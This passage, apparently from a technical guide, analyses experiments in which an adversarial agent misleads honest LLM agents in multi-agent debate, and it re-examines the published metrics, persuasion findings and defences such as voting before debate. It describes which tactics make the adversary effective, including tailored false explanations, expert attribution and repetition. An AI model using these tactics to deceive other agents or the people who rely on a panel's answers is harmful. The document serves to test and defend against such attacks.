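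To separate the effects properly, take the control panel's final answers, replace the third agent's with the adversary's wrong ones, and count again. The vote is right on 36 of the questions that Agents 1 and 2 both opened right, plus the two they corrected, which makes 38. Losing the vote therefore costs 12 points by the end of the debate, from 50 to 38. The adversary's four additional successes cost the other 4, from 38 to 34. (Those 4 points also include any good that the honest third agent's arguments did, because the attacked panel never heard them.)

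Debate changes how closely the agents' mistakes are related, so a tester has to redo this count on the final answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three copies of a model that read each other's answers with three that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Over long debates, the agents that read each other's answers became nearly equivalent to one independent voter, while those that worked alone stayed more independent. When the other two agents nearly always agree, the third seat rarely casts the deciding vote, so the lost-vote effect can shrink during a debate even as persuasion makes the panel less accurate.

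### Agreement and attack success

Amayuelas and colleagues report changes in both vote accuracy and agreement with the adversary, and consider an adversary persuasive when accuracy falls and agreement rises. Agreement alone is a poor guide to harm. In the invented test, 20 answers change to match the adversary's, but only eight of them had been right.

Agreement with the adversary is also a misleading measure when the adversary disobeys and gives right answers. With GPT-4o on MMLU, the adversary was giving the right answer only half as often by the end, so the honest agents had fewer chances to agree with it on one. Total agreement fell from 33.5% to 23.5%, which makes the attack look like a failure. If we treat their answers as independent, though, agreement on *wrong* answers rose from about 5% to 10%. This is a rough estimate, but a tester with the raw answers could count those cases exactly.

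Attack success rate is closer to what an operator cares about, since it measures how often an attack turns a correct group answer wrong. It doesn't show how the attack worked. In Liu and colleagues' test, the single adversary with an assigned answer had a success rate of 14.8%, but only 2.1% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In that setup, a false report can mislead the reviewing agent, the model that chooses the final answer, without persuading any honest debater.

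The correct-to-wrong rate is also incomplete, because it may not count agents that abandon a right answer without adopting a wrong one. In one of Liu and colleagues' debates, with three compromised agents out of five, both honest agents first named the right film, then one changed its answer to "Inconclusive" and the other to "Ambiguous". Neither adopted the adversaries' answer, but the reviewing agent was left with no clear defense of the right one. A tester should decide in advance whether such a change counts as a wrong answer, and report it separately if possible.

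Attack success rate also does not count questions answered wrongly without the attack but correctly under it. Nilayam and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 panels on hard maths problems with and without an adversary using the same model. Of the honest agents' final answers, 78 were right only in the clean panel and 78 only in the attacked one. Each panel ended with 1,173 right answers, so the adversary made no net difference. Applying the attack success formula to these individual answers would still give 78/1,173, or 6.6%. Scoring a second clean run as if it were an attack would show how much of a reported success rate is ordinary variation between runs.

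### When almost every change is already harmful

In the invented test, the adversary doubles the flip rate from 10% to 20% but raises the harmful-revision rate only from 90% to 92%, because the honest panel's rate was already close to the maximum. Of the honest panel's 20 changes, 4 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 14 replaced one wrong answer with another, and 2 corrected a wrong answer. The harmful-revision rate counts the first 18 as harmful because they end in a wrong answer. The adversary adds four more harmful changes, which brings the rate to 22/24. Adding 20 harmful changes and no good ones would have raised it only to 38/40, or 95%.

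On a stronger panel, the same four switches would raise the harmful-revision rate more. If the honest agents had made only four changes, two harmful and two corrective, the rate would be 50%, and four more harmful changes would raise it to 6/8, or 75%. The rate is therefore least sensitive on panels whose honest agents are weak.

Nilayam and colleagues, who introduced the flip rate for this reason, found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-70B. Adding an adversary running the same model left the harmful-revision rate almost unchanged, at 87.2% compared with 89.1% without one, while the flip rate more than doubled. The share of honest agents' answers that changed in the first exchange rose from 21.8% to 38.5%. Multiplying this share by the harmful-revision rate shows that harmful changes rose from about 19% to 34% of all honest answers. The harmful-revision rate does not reflect this increase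 because it divides by the number of changes, which also rose.

The flip rate counts a question as soon as one honest agent ends wrong, so it rises with the number of honest agents. If each agent independently loses 5% of its right answers, the flip rate is 9.8% with two honest agents and 14.3% with three. Nilayam and colleagues compared clean panels that had three honest agents with attacked panels that had two, which tends to make the adversary look less harmful than it was. Tracking the same number of honest agents in both panels avoids this bias. The correct-to-wrong rate also avoids it, because it counts each answer separately. It uses every right opening answer, including those on questions where the honest agents disagreed.

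## Reading the three-agent results of 2024 and their follow-ups

Amayuelas and colleagues published experiments in November 2024 in which three copies of one model debated, with one copy acting as the adversary. Each copy gave an opening answer, and two exchanges followed. The experiments used five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and the smaller, downloadable Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. All five are now obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current system would do. The experiments still matter because later researchers copied the design and people still quote the headline figures.

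The four datasets include MMLU and TruthfulQA, both mentioned earlier. The other two are MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and Scalr, which tests legal reading with questions from US Supreme Court cases.

### Losses by model and dataset

The first table gives the accuracy of the majority vote, adversary included, on the opening answers and after two exchanges.

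| Model | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) | MedMCQA (%) | Scalr (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4 → 60.0 | 81.0 → 75.0 | 70.5 → 64.9 | 58.1 → 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2 → 21.6 | 55.6 → 26.0 | 43.2 → 23.2 | 43.6 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0 → 24.8 | 44.2 → 18.8 | 34.2 → 11.0 | 33.4 → 19.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41.6 → 32.4 | 59.0 → 35.8 | 28.6 → 16.8 | 33.0 → 23.6 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 47.8 → 31.2 | 55.0 → 46.4 | 29.6 → 20.6 | 43.0 → 32.4 |

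The second table gives the honest agents' average agreement with the adversary over the same period.

| Model | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) | MedMCQA (%) | Scalr (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.6 → 23.2 | 33.5 → 23.5 | 33.5 → 28.8 | 18.1 → 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.7 → 62.8 | 32.5 → 60.0 | 24.0 → 63.8 | 15.8 → 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.8 → 51.7 | 20.1 → 59.2 | 30.0 → 72.9 | 10.0 → 51.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 24.6 → 42.3 | 23.7 → 43.7 | 27.9 → 54.4 | 15.8 → 45.7 |
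| Yi 1.5 9B | 23.5 → 42.9 | 35.5 → 45.3 | 28.5 → 51.9 | 18.5 → 41.8 |

Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 cases, and both exceptions involved GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 lost between 20 and 30 points on every dataset. The Llama panel's final accuracy on MMLU was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options.

For every model except GPT-4o, agreement with the adversary rose as accuracy fell, but the two changes differed in size. On Scalr, the honest Llama agents' agreement with the adversary rose by 41.9 points, while their own accuracy fell by 18.8 points. Most of the difference must come from agents that were already wrong and switched from their own wrong answer to the adversary's. On the same dataset, GPT-3.5's agreement with the adversary rose less than Llama's, but its vote accuracy fell more (22.2 points against 14.4).

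### How much of the headline loss is the lost vote

Amayuelas and colleagues say that an adversary lowers the system's accuracy by "10% to almost 40%". That range is bigger than anything in the first table because they compare the final vote of an all-honest panel with the final vote of an attacked one. The table compares the attacked panel's opening vote with its final vote. The opening vote already includes the adversary's wrong vote, so this within-debate loss leaves out whatever accuracy the panel lost by including the adversary.

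The percentages in the headline are almost certainly percentage points. In the same sentence, the honest agents' individual accuracy is said to fall by up to 30%, which is close to the largest such drop over a debate, 28.1 points for GPT-3.5 on MMLU. The largest relative drop was at least 63%, the share of their accuracy that Llama's honest agents lost on MedMCQA.

The opening answers give a rough estimate of the lost-vote effect. Three copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so their vote is usually only a little more accurate than a single copy. The honest agents' average opening accuracy can therefore stand in for the accuracy of an honest panel's opening vote. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, that average was 61.6% and the attacked panel's opening vote was 55.6% accurate, so the lost vote lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Accuracy fell another 29.6 points during the debate, for a total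 drop of 35.6.

The next table averages the same calculation over the four datasets.

| Model | Lost vote at the opening (points) | Further loss during debate (points) | Total (points) | Lost vote as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | less than 0.1 | 7.6 | nearly all |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.6 | 24.4 | 33.0 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 18.8 | 29.9 | 37% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 8.7 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 39% |
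| Yi 1.5 9B | 8.7 | 11.2 | 19.9 | 44% |

So roughly a third of the accuracy loss for the four weaker models, and nearly all of it for GPT-4o, was there before any agent had read another's answer. These shares are probably a bit low, since for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA the shortcut attributes 8.3 points to the lost vote, while the fuller calculation with correlated agents gave 9 to 14.

Across the 20 cases, the estimated total losses range from 3 to 36 points, reasonably close to the published range of 10 to almost 40. The low end may be too low because the estimate assumes that an honest panel would have gained nothing from debating. The smallest total is for GPT-4o on Scalr. If the true loss there was 10 points, the honest panel must have finished at about 77%, about 7 points above one agent's opening accuracy. That's believable, since GPT-4o's honest agents improved by 5 points on Scalr even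 with an adversary among them.

Honest panels also lose some accuracy during debate, so persuasion by the adversary doesn't explain all of the loss. For the weaker models, though, the loss without an adversary looks small next to the loss under attack. The attacked Llama panel lost 25.4 points on MMLU, while three honest copies of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, tested by Wynn and colleagues, lost 3.8. The questions and models weren't identical, so the difference of about 22 points only roughly estimates the adversary's effect.

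### Why GPT-4o's vote sometimes improved

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's two honest agents became slightly less accurate during the debate, but the vote became more accurate because those two agents came to agree with each other. The published agreement scores measure how often they agreed.

| Dataset | Honest agents' accuracy (%) | Honest agents agree with each other (%) | Adversary gives the right answer (%) | Vote accuracy (%) |
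|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 66.6 → 65.3 | 59.8 → 85.6 | 11.2 → 4.4 | 57.4 → 60.0 |
| Scalr | 70.0 → 74.9 | 62.4 → 80.3 | 11.7 → 2.9 | 58.1 → 66.9 |
| MMLU | 85.0 → 83.5 | 83.0 → 79.0 | 33.0 → 16.0 | 81.0 → 75.0 |
| MedMCQA | 75.7 → 68.9 | 86.7 → 86.1 | 24.6 → 11.7 | 70.5 → 64.9 |

When one of the three agents is an adversary, the panel usually needs both honest agents to be right on the same question. Two honest agents that are each right 66% of the time, but often on different questions, will lose many votes. If they become right on the same 66%, the vote improves even though neither agent is more accurate. This happened on TruthfulQA, where the honest agents disagreed on 40% of the questions at the start and 14% at the end. On Scalr they also converged, and their individual accuracy rose as well.

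On MMLU and MedMCQA, the honest agents already agreed on more than 80% of questions, so they had much less to gain by converging. GPT-4o's honest agents clearly got worse only on MedMCQA, where their accuracy fell by about 7 points. On MMLU, the vote's accuracy fell 6 points, partly because the adversary followed its instructions more often as the debate went on.

I would be careful about building much on any single one of these changes.

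In a single run of 100 questions, the standard error of the net change is about 4.5 points if a fifth of the votes change during debate. GPT-4o's changes were −6.0, −5.6, +2.6 and +8.8 points, so only the gain on Scalr approaches two standard errors. Its MedMCQA and Scalr results, like those on MMLU, seem to come from incomplete runs, because five full runs can't average to figures such as 75.7%. The data do support the contrast with GPT-3.5, which lost at least 20 points every time.

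### Whether GPT-4o resists better

Amayuelas and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the most resilient of the five models. But every model faced an adversary that was a copy of itself, so we can't tell from this experiment whether GPT-4o's honest agents held firm because they are hard to persuade or because GPT-4o is bad at arguing for something false.

The MMLU results give some reason to suspect the second explanation. The GPT-4o adversary opened with the right answer on 33% of questions and the Yi adversary on 25%, compared with 7% to 18% for the other three models. GPT-4o and Yi also lost the least accuracy during debate, at 6.0 and 8.6 points, while the others lost more than 23. But five models are too few to establish a pattern, and on the other datasets Yi's losses were still moderate even though its adversary opened with the right answer much less often.

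Separating a model's ability to persuade from its ability to resist persuasion requires testing different models against each other. Five models give 25 pairings of honest agents and adversary, and the 2024 experiments ran only the five in which both are the same model. Averaging over adversaries would show how well each model resists, and averaging over honest agents would show how well each one persuades. Even two extra panels would help a lot, one with honest GPT-4o agents and a GPT-3.5 adversary, and one with the roles reversed. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) measures persuasiveness and susceptibility separately in conversations between models, and finds that susceptibility varies substantially.

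The best evidence that GPT-4o resisted comes from Wiesmeier and colleagues, who varied the model of the leader that receives misleading advice on the pipe problem. GPT-4o mini rejected the wrong answer in 47% of trials, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini never accepted it (95% interval for acceptance 0% to 12%). However, the test used only one problem, and the leader had been warned about its adviser. A leader also counted as "misled" only if it adopted the adviser's particular answer. GPT-4o often avoided that answer but still got the problem wrong, and it was correct in only 62% of trials.

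GPT-4o did far worse in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, where it scored only 27.3% on MMLU-Pro under sustained misleading persuasion over several turns. The two results are compatible if agreement from another agent helps a model keep its answer. GPT-4o faced the persuader alone in that test, but in a three-agent debate each honest GPT-4o agent reads one wrong answer and one honest answer, and on MMLU the honest answer usually matches its own.

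Osimi and Khoriaty, in a forum post, also found GPT-4o teams hard to sabotage. On AI2 ARC, a set of school science questions, honest teams scored 92%, and teams with many adversarial agents still scored above 86%. But these questions are easy for GPT-4o (a single copy scored 90%), and agents are less likely to change answers when they are confident in them.

GPT-4o probably resisted the adversary better than GPT-3.5 did, but the 2024 tables can't show by how much. An operator who picks a model because it lost little accuracy against a copy of itself may find that it loses more against an adversary that runs on a different model.

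### A closer replication with newer models

*When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. The researchers, a different team from the one that wrote *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, reused the 2024 adversary prompt almost word for word and again ran opening answers plus two exchanges. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. They varied the panel from one to five honest agents, with one or two adversaries.

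They also dealt with some problems with the earlier design. The adversary always argued for the option listed just after the correct one, which left no choice of target. On the main question set, a mix of questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and CommonsenseQA, adversaries adopted the assigned answer 96% of the time, so failure to follow instructions can't explain much of the result.

With two honest agents and one adversary, accuracy changed as follows:

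| Model | First exchange (points) | Second exchange (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −30 | −15 | −45 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −16 | −16 | −32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 | −14 | −31 |
| QwQ-32B | −3 | −2 | −5 |

These losses are measured within a debate, so they are comparable with the first table in this section, not with the headline range. GPT-3.5 lost 45 points here, compared with 20 to 30 in 2024. One likely cause is that the agents in these debates revised one after another, rather than all at once as in 2024. A later speaker could therefore read what an earlier one had just written, including any mistake it had picked up from the adversary.

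Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of speaking order by comparing three arrangements. Panels did best against the adversary when everyone revised at once, and worst when agents spoke in turn from the start, so that even their opening answers weren't independent. The arrangement in the table, where agents first answer independently and then revise in turn, fell in between. Changing the speaking order therefore changes the strength of the attack, so a published accuracy loss means little unless the order is stated.

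GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, both released after GPT-4o, each lost more than 30 points of accuracy, so the vulnerability isn't limited to GPT-3.5-era models. QwQ-32B's accuracy hardly changed. The presence of a second honest agent doesn't fully explain this, because with only one honest agent facing the adversary, QwQ lost 14 points while the other three models lost 52 to 58. But as in 2024, each panel used the same model for the adversary and the honest agents, so QwQ might also be a less convincing adversary. Losses shrank for most models on larger panels, falling to between 5 and 17 points with five honest agents.

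### Different kinds of question

To compare kinds of task, Zhang and colleagues use a score they call the System Defense Index. It considers only honest agents that didn't open with the adversary's answer, and for each question it multiplies two quantities:

SDI = (*T*<sub>first</sub> / (*T* + 1)) × (share of these agents' answers, over all rounds, that differ from the adversary's).

*T* is the number of rounds, counting the opening answers, and *T*<sub>first</sub> is the average round in which the honest agents first give the adversary's answer. If an agent never gives it, its round is counted as *T* + 1. Suppose that one of two honest agents adopts the adversary's answer in round 2 of 3 and keeps it, and the other never does. Then *T*<sub>first</sub> is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, and four of the six answers differ from the adversary's, so the score is 3/4 × 4/6 = 0.5. If both agents adopt the adversary's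 answer in round 2 and keep it, the score is 2/4 × 2/6, or about 0.17.

An agent scores higher on the index the longer it takes to adopt the adversary's answer, a delay that accuracy doesn't measure. But the score doesn't depend on whether the agent's answers are right, so an agent that drops a correct answer for one that is also not the adversary's still gets the full score. The index therefore measures how far the adversary's answer spreads, and it can't be converted into lost accuracy.

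With one adversary, averaged over the five panel sizes, the scores were:

| Model | Knowledge questions | Long stories | Bias questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The knowledge questions are the mixed set described above. The long stories come from MuSR, a dataset of murder mysteries and similar puzzles that require several steps of reasoning. The bias questions come from the CEB benchmark and involve stereotypes and toxic language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents stick to their answers more when they rely on what they already know than when they work from a long text. Both models show this pattern, which supports the conclusion, but there were only 50 stories, and they may be harder than the knowledge questions. Agents that are less sure of an answer would presumably give it up more easily, whatever the source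 of their information. Comparing the two kinds of task when agents start with equal accuracy on both would settle this.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the adversary out until the honest agents had reached a consensus, the adversary's answer spread less than when it took part from the start. This result also fits the explanation of GPT-4o's results given above.

### The 2026 figures

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single adversary lowers a panel's accuracy by 10–40% and raises consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. It also finds that extra agents, longer debates and simple warnings don't reliably help, and that better-prepared arguments can make the attack more damaging. The accuracy range is nearly identical to the headline result from 2024. It supports the claim that a persuasive adversary can do serious damage, but it doesn't settle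 the main question about the 2024 result, which is how much of the drop came from losing an honest agent's vote.

Another 2026 test, by Liu and colleagues, found much less persuasion. In its panels of five agents, no adversarial attack led more than 3.3% of the initially correct honest agents to switch to a wrong answer, even when three of the five members colluded. Unlike the agents of 2024, those agents could search documents to check a claim.

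## Choosing the number of rounds: why honest agents switch and whether they recover

A longer debate gives the adversary more turns to argue, but also gives honest agents more chances to return to a right answer they have given up. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether they do by running three-agent debates on TruthfulQA for up to nine rounds (the opening answers plus eight exchanges). The vote's accuracy did not recover, and they concluded that honest agents that switch to the wrong answer do not switch back.

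Their graph shows only the accuracy of the vote, though, which would also stay low if as many agents returned to the right answer in each round as abandoned it. Counting each agent's changes separately would show whether this happened.

### How quickly honest agents give way

Amayuelas and colleagues stopped their main 2024 experiments after two exchanges but published the accuracy at every step. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-3.5's two honest agents. The last two columns show the net loss in each exchange as a share of the correct answers the agents had before it.

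| Dataset | Opening (%) | After one exchange (%) | After two (%) | Share lost, first exchange | Share lost, second exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 55.5 | 41.4 | 28.3 | 25% | 32% |
| MMLU | 61.6 | 52.7 | 33.5 | 14% | 36% |
| MedMCQA | 53.6 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 22% | 27% |
| Scalr | 53.3 | 43.9 | 32.3 | 18% | 26% |

On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by 14 points in the first exchange and 13 in the second. The second drop was proportionally larger because the agents had fewer right answers left. Across the four weaker models, this proportional loss grew from the first exchange to the second in 13 of 16 cases, and all three exceptions were on MedMCQA.

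A likely reason is that honest agents lose each other's support. At the first exchange, an honest agent with the right answer usually reads one wrong response and one correct one. If the other honest agent then switches, the agent that kept the right answer reads two wrong responses at the next exchange, as Agent 2 did in the buffer overflow debate.

### A two-state model

A simple model shows why recovery matters so much in a long debate. Suppose that at each exchange a share *L* of the right answers turn wrong and a share *R* of the wrong answers turn right. If accuracy is now *a*, after the next exchange it will be

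*a*(1 − *L*) + (1 − *a*)*R*.

Take an opening accuracy of 60% and a loss rate of 30%. The only difference between the rows below is the recovery rate.

| Recovery rate | Opening | 1 exchange | 2 exchanges | 4 exchanges | 8 exchanges | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 44% | 34% | 22% | 16% | 14% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy settles where losses and recoveries balance, at *R*/(*L* + *R*), regardless of the opening accuracy. Each exchange multiplies the gap between current accuracy and this level by 1 − *L* − *R*. An operator who cuts the loss rate *L* but leaves the recovery rate *R* near zero therefore slows the damage but doesn't prevent it if the debate runs long enough.

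*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same equations for a single model that repeatedly revises its own answer. Each revision depends only on the latest answer, so treating the two rates as constant for a given question is reasonable. In a debate, the rates can change because the other agents' answers also change.

GPT-3.5's results on TruthfulQA show that the rates changed between exchanges. Constant rates could produce its successive accuracies of 55.5%, 41.4% and 28.3% only if the recovery rate were about −10%, which is impossible. If the recovery rate was 5% throughout, the loss rate must have risen from 29% to 39%. The constant-rate model can suggest where a debate is heading, but a tester shouldn't use it to forecast the ninth exchange from the first two.

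### Recovery depends on who still has the right answer

Hao and colleagues measured both kinds of switch in experiments with five copies of GPT-4o. They looked at agents that had kept their opening answer when asked to reconsider alone, and grouped them by how many of the other four agents had the right answer.

| Other agents with the right answer | Right agents that adopt a wrong answer | Wrong agents that move to the right answer |
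|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 95.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 61.3% | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 24.9% | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 6.5% | 89.2% |

The two columns come from different tests. Hao and colleagues showed the right agents reasoning that the other copies had written, but showed the wrong agents made-up peer answers with no reasoning. The panel also had no adversary and held only one exchange, so the exact rates won't carry over to a three-agent attack.

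Still, the pattern fits the 2024 results well. An agent with no allies is much more likely to switch, which would make losses speed up. Once both honest agents have switched, no agent on the panel offers the right answer, and one would have to rediscover it alone. Hao's agents did so about one time in eighteen.

Other tests have found similarly low recovery rates. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which studies how true but misleading information affects agents, followed three-agent teams through one exchange on medical and cybersecurity questions. Of 232 teams whose opening vote was right, 55 (24%) ended up wrong, while 11 (5%) of another 232 whose opening vote was wrong ended up right. If those rates held at every exchange, accuracy would settle at about 17%.

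*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) added a malicious agent to a group of GPT-4.1 agents discussing news stories. The malicious agent argued from misinformation written by GPT-5, while each of the other agents had true but partial evidence. Of the discussions that picked up the misinformation early, only 12.6% ended without it. GPT-4.1 could recognise all of these falsehoods when it had the complete article, but the honest agents lacked the evidence to reject them, and this shortage grew during the discussion. After three rounds, the agents retained 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% without a malicious agent.

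Even when every agent is honest, debate can lead a panel to abandon a right answer that most of its members started with. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debates among ten copies of a model with ten copies correcting their own work in isolation. With a Ministral model on hard maths word problems, the debaters got 100 questions wrong that the isolated agents got right. On 56 of these, most of the debaters had been right in the first round.

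But recovery isn't always rare. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two honest reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, debated questions about cause and effect. When they disagreed at the start, debate corrected far more answers than it spoiled. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. In both studies, the agents with the right answer faced opponents who, unlike an adversary, could change their answers.

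Newer models may also switch less in either direction. In Qian's honest debates about survey questions, agents changed their chosen option in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. When agents switch that rarely in both directions, accuracy hardly changes over a short debate, and its eventual level matters much less. But those questions had no right answer and the panels had no adversary. In the replication by Zhang, Kan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini still lost accuracy at both exchanges when debating with an adversary.

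### Switches that need no adversary

In a control condition, Hao and colleagues found that some honest agents switch answers even when they reconsider alone. In two other conditions, which started from the same initial answers, agents saw either the other agents' answers or both their answers and their reasoning. The researchers then classified each switch by the least information that produced it.

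| What the agent needed to see | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Other agents' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Their reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

These figures cover 5,200 answers to MMLU-Pro questions on which the five copies disagreed. Half of the 913 changes from right to wrong needed no contact with another agent. About a third happened only after the agent saw other agents' answers, and 18% only after it saw their reasoning. An agent that changed its answer alone might also have given in to a persuasive peer, so the shares depend partly on the order in which Hao and colleagues assigned the causes.

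The rate of spontaneous switching varies widely between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 48%, when it could see the other copies' answers. A tester therefore needs to measure this baseline on the model under test rather than use GPT-4o's.

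*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models switch to a wrong answer even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Hu and Qu gave six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions from seven datasets and recorded the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability. They then inserted a few lines of text and asked again. In the main test, six lines asserted the same wrong answer, and only the supposed source varied. The table shows how many initially right answers turned wrong.

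| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same claim from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The same claim from named peers, in conversational language | 66.8% |
| The same claim from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

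Most of the effect remained when the speaker was removed. The effect was somewhat weaker with numbered persons than with no speaker, and numbered persons are probably the closest match to the 2024 debates, where each response was labeled "One agent solution". Only the expert panel clearly increased the effect.

Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat the inserted text as evidence, whoever it comes from. In a further test with two of the models, a bare wrong assertion overturned 97.0% of right answers, and the same words introduced as an unrelated random string still overturned 52.0%. Repetition can also have the same effect as agreement. Six copies of one unattributed line overturned 74.7% of right answers, while six different named speakers overturned 62.7%.

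The 66.5% is too high to use as an estimate for a debate. All six lines supported the wrong answer that each model was already most likely to give. In a three-agent panel, an honest agent usually sees one right answer beside the adversary's wrong one, at least at the start. Hu and Qu's measure also counts a change to any wrong answer, not only the one the lines supported. Even when the six unattributed lines asserted the *right* answer, 25.7% of initially right answers turned wrong, so the inserted text itself seems to have disrupted some of these models.

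### What the arguments add

Agents can switch after merely seeing a wrong answer, so much of the persuasion effect may occur without any argument. Terms like "conformity" or "peer pressure" can lead a tester to blame the adversary's social influence when repeated text would have had the same result.

Plausible arguments still make models more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues showed models a single peer that favoured a wrong answer, first without an explanation and then with a plausible wrong explanation written for that question. The rate at which models adopted the wrong answer rose from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The questions were again chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, and the explanations also made the messages longer. But all three models adopted the wrong answer more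 often with a tailored explanation than with irrelevant text that resembled reasoning, so length is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

The reasoning may matter much less in honest debate. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct. One exchange raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Asking the models to judge again on their own produced about 80% of that jump. Showing them only each other's verdicts produced 91.5%, so the written reasons accounted for little of the agreement. An adversary writes its reasons to mislead, so Hao's tailored explanations are a better guide to an attack.

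*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that agents resist misleading information better in thinking mode, where a model works through a problem before answering, but that agents also persuade others more easily when their thinking is visible. To measure how much the adversary's argument contributes, a tester can run the same attack twice, once showing the other agents its full response and once showing them only its answer.

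### Voting before the debate

If honest agents rarely recover, the operator can avoid the persuasion effect by taking the vote before the agents read each other's answers. In the 2024 experiments, the opening vote was more accurate than the final vote for all four weaker models on every dataset, even with the adversary's wrong vote included. The difference ranged from 8.6 to 29.6 points and averaged 17. Accuracy fell with each exchange in all 16 cases, so one exchange would have been better than two but worse than none. For GPT-4o, gains and losses cancelled out, so voting early would have made no difference on average.

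Voting early doesn't restore the lost vote, and it gives up whatever an honest debate would have gained. The most favourable estimate of that gain comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, where debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic and a majority vote scored 69.0%, a much bigger gap than the 4 points on grade-school maths. Newer results are less favourable. On a similar arithmetic test with Qwen2.5-7B, Choi and colleagues recorded 99.0% for the opening vote and 76.0% after two exchanges. Debate did raise the accuracy of Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o panel over all 4,900 questions, by 1.1 points from 76.2% to 77.35%. But the panel reached the same accuracy when the agents reconsidered alone, which used fewer tokens and would have given an adversary no chance to persuade the others.

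Longer honest debates don't reliably raise accuracy. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, when every agent could read every other agent's responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two exchanges to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found a slight downward trend in accuracy over one to ten rounds of honest debate, despite a jump at the tenth. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to fluctuate or level off with more rounds.

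An operator can compare the gain with the risk. Let *g* be the points that debate adds on an honest panel, *d* the points it loses on an attacked one, and *q* the chance that the panel contains an adversary. Debate raises expected accuracy only if (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than *qd*, which means

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *d*).

If honest debate gains 4 points and an adversary causes the average loss of 17, debate is worthwhile only if fewer than about 19% of panels contain an adversary. A gain of 1.1 points lowers the limit to 6%, and the early arithmetic result raises it to 43%. If honest debate loses accuracy, as it did for Choi and colleagues, debate isn't worthwhile for accuracy even if no panel contains an adversary. These examples combine gains and losses from different models and questions, so operators should measure both on their own system. The loss also depends on how the group reaches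 its answer. Liu and colleagues, whose panels used a reviewing agent, found roughly the same attack success after one, two or three exchanges.

One compromise is to let agents debate but make them less likely to abandon right answers. Choi and colleagues tried a rule under which an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous majority. With Qwen2.5-7B and two exchanges, this raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. They tested the rule only on panels of honest agents. With one adversary among three agents, it would protect the right answer whenever both honest agents opened with it. It would also preserve the adversary's wrong answer whenever an honest agent opened with that answer.

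An operator who holds a debate should at least save the opening answers and run any outside checks on them before the debate starts. Before Shu's judges read one another's answers, they disagreed on about two thirds of the cases the panel got wrong. After three exchanges, they agreed on every remaining wrong answer, so disagreement no longer helped locate errors.

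## Choosing the group size and allowing for several adversaries

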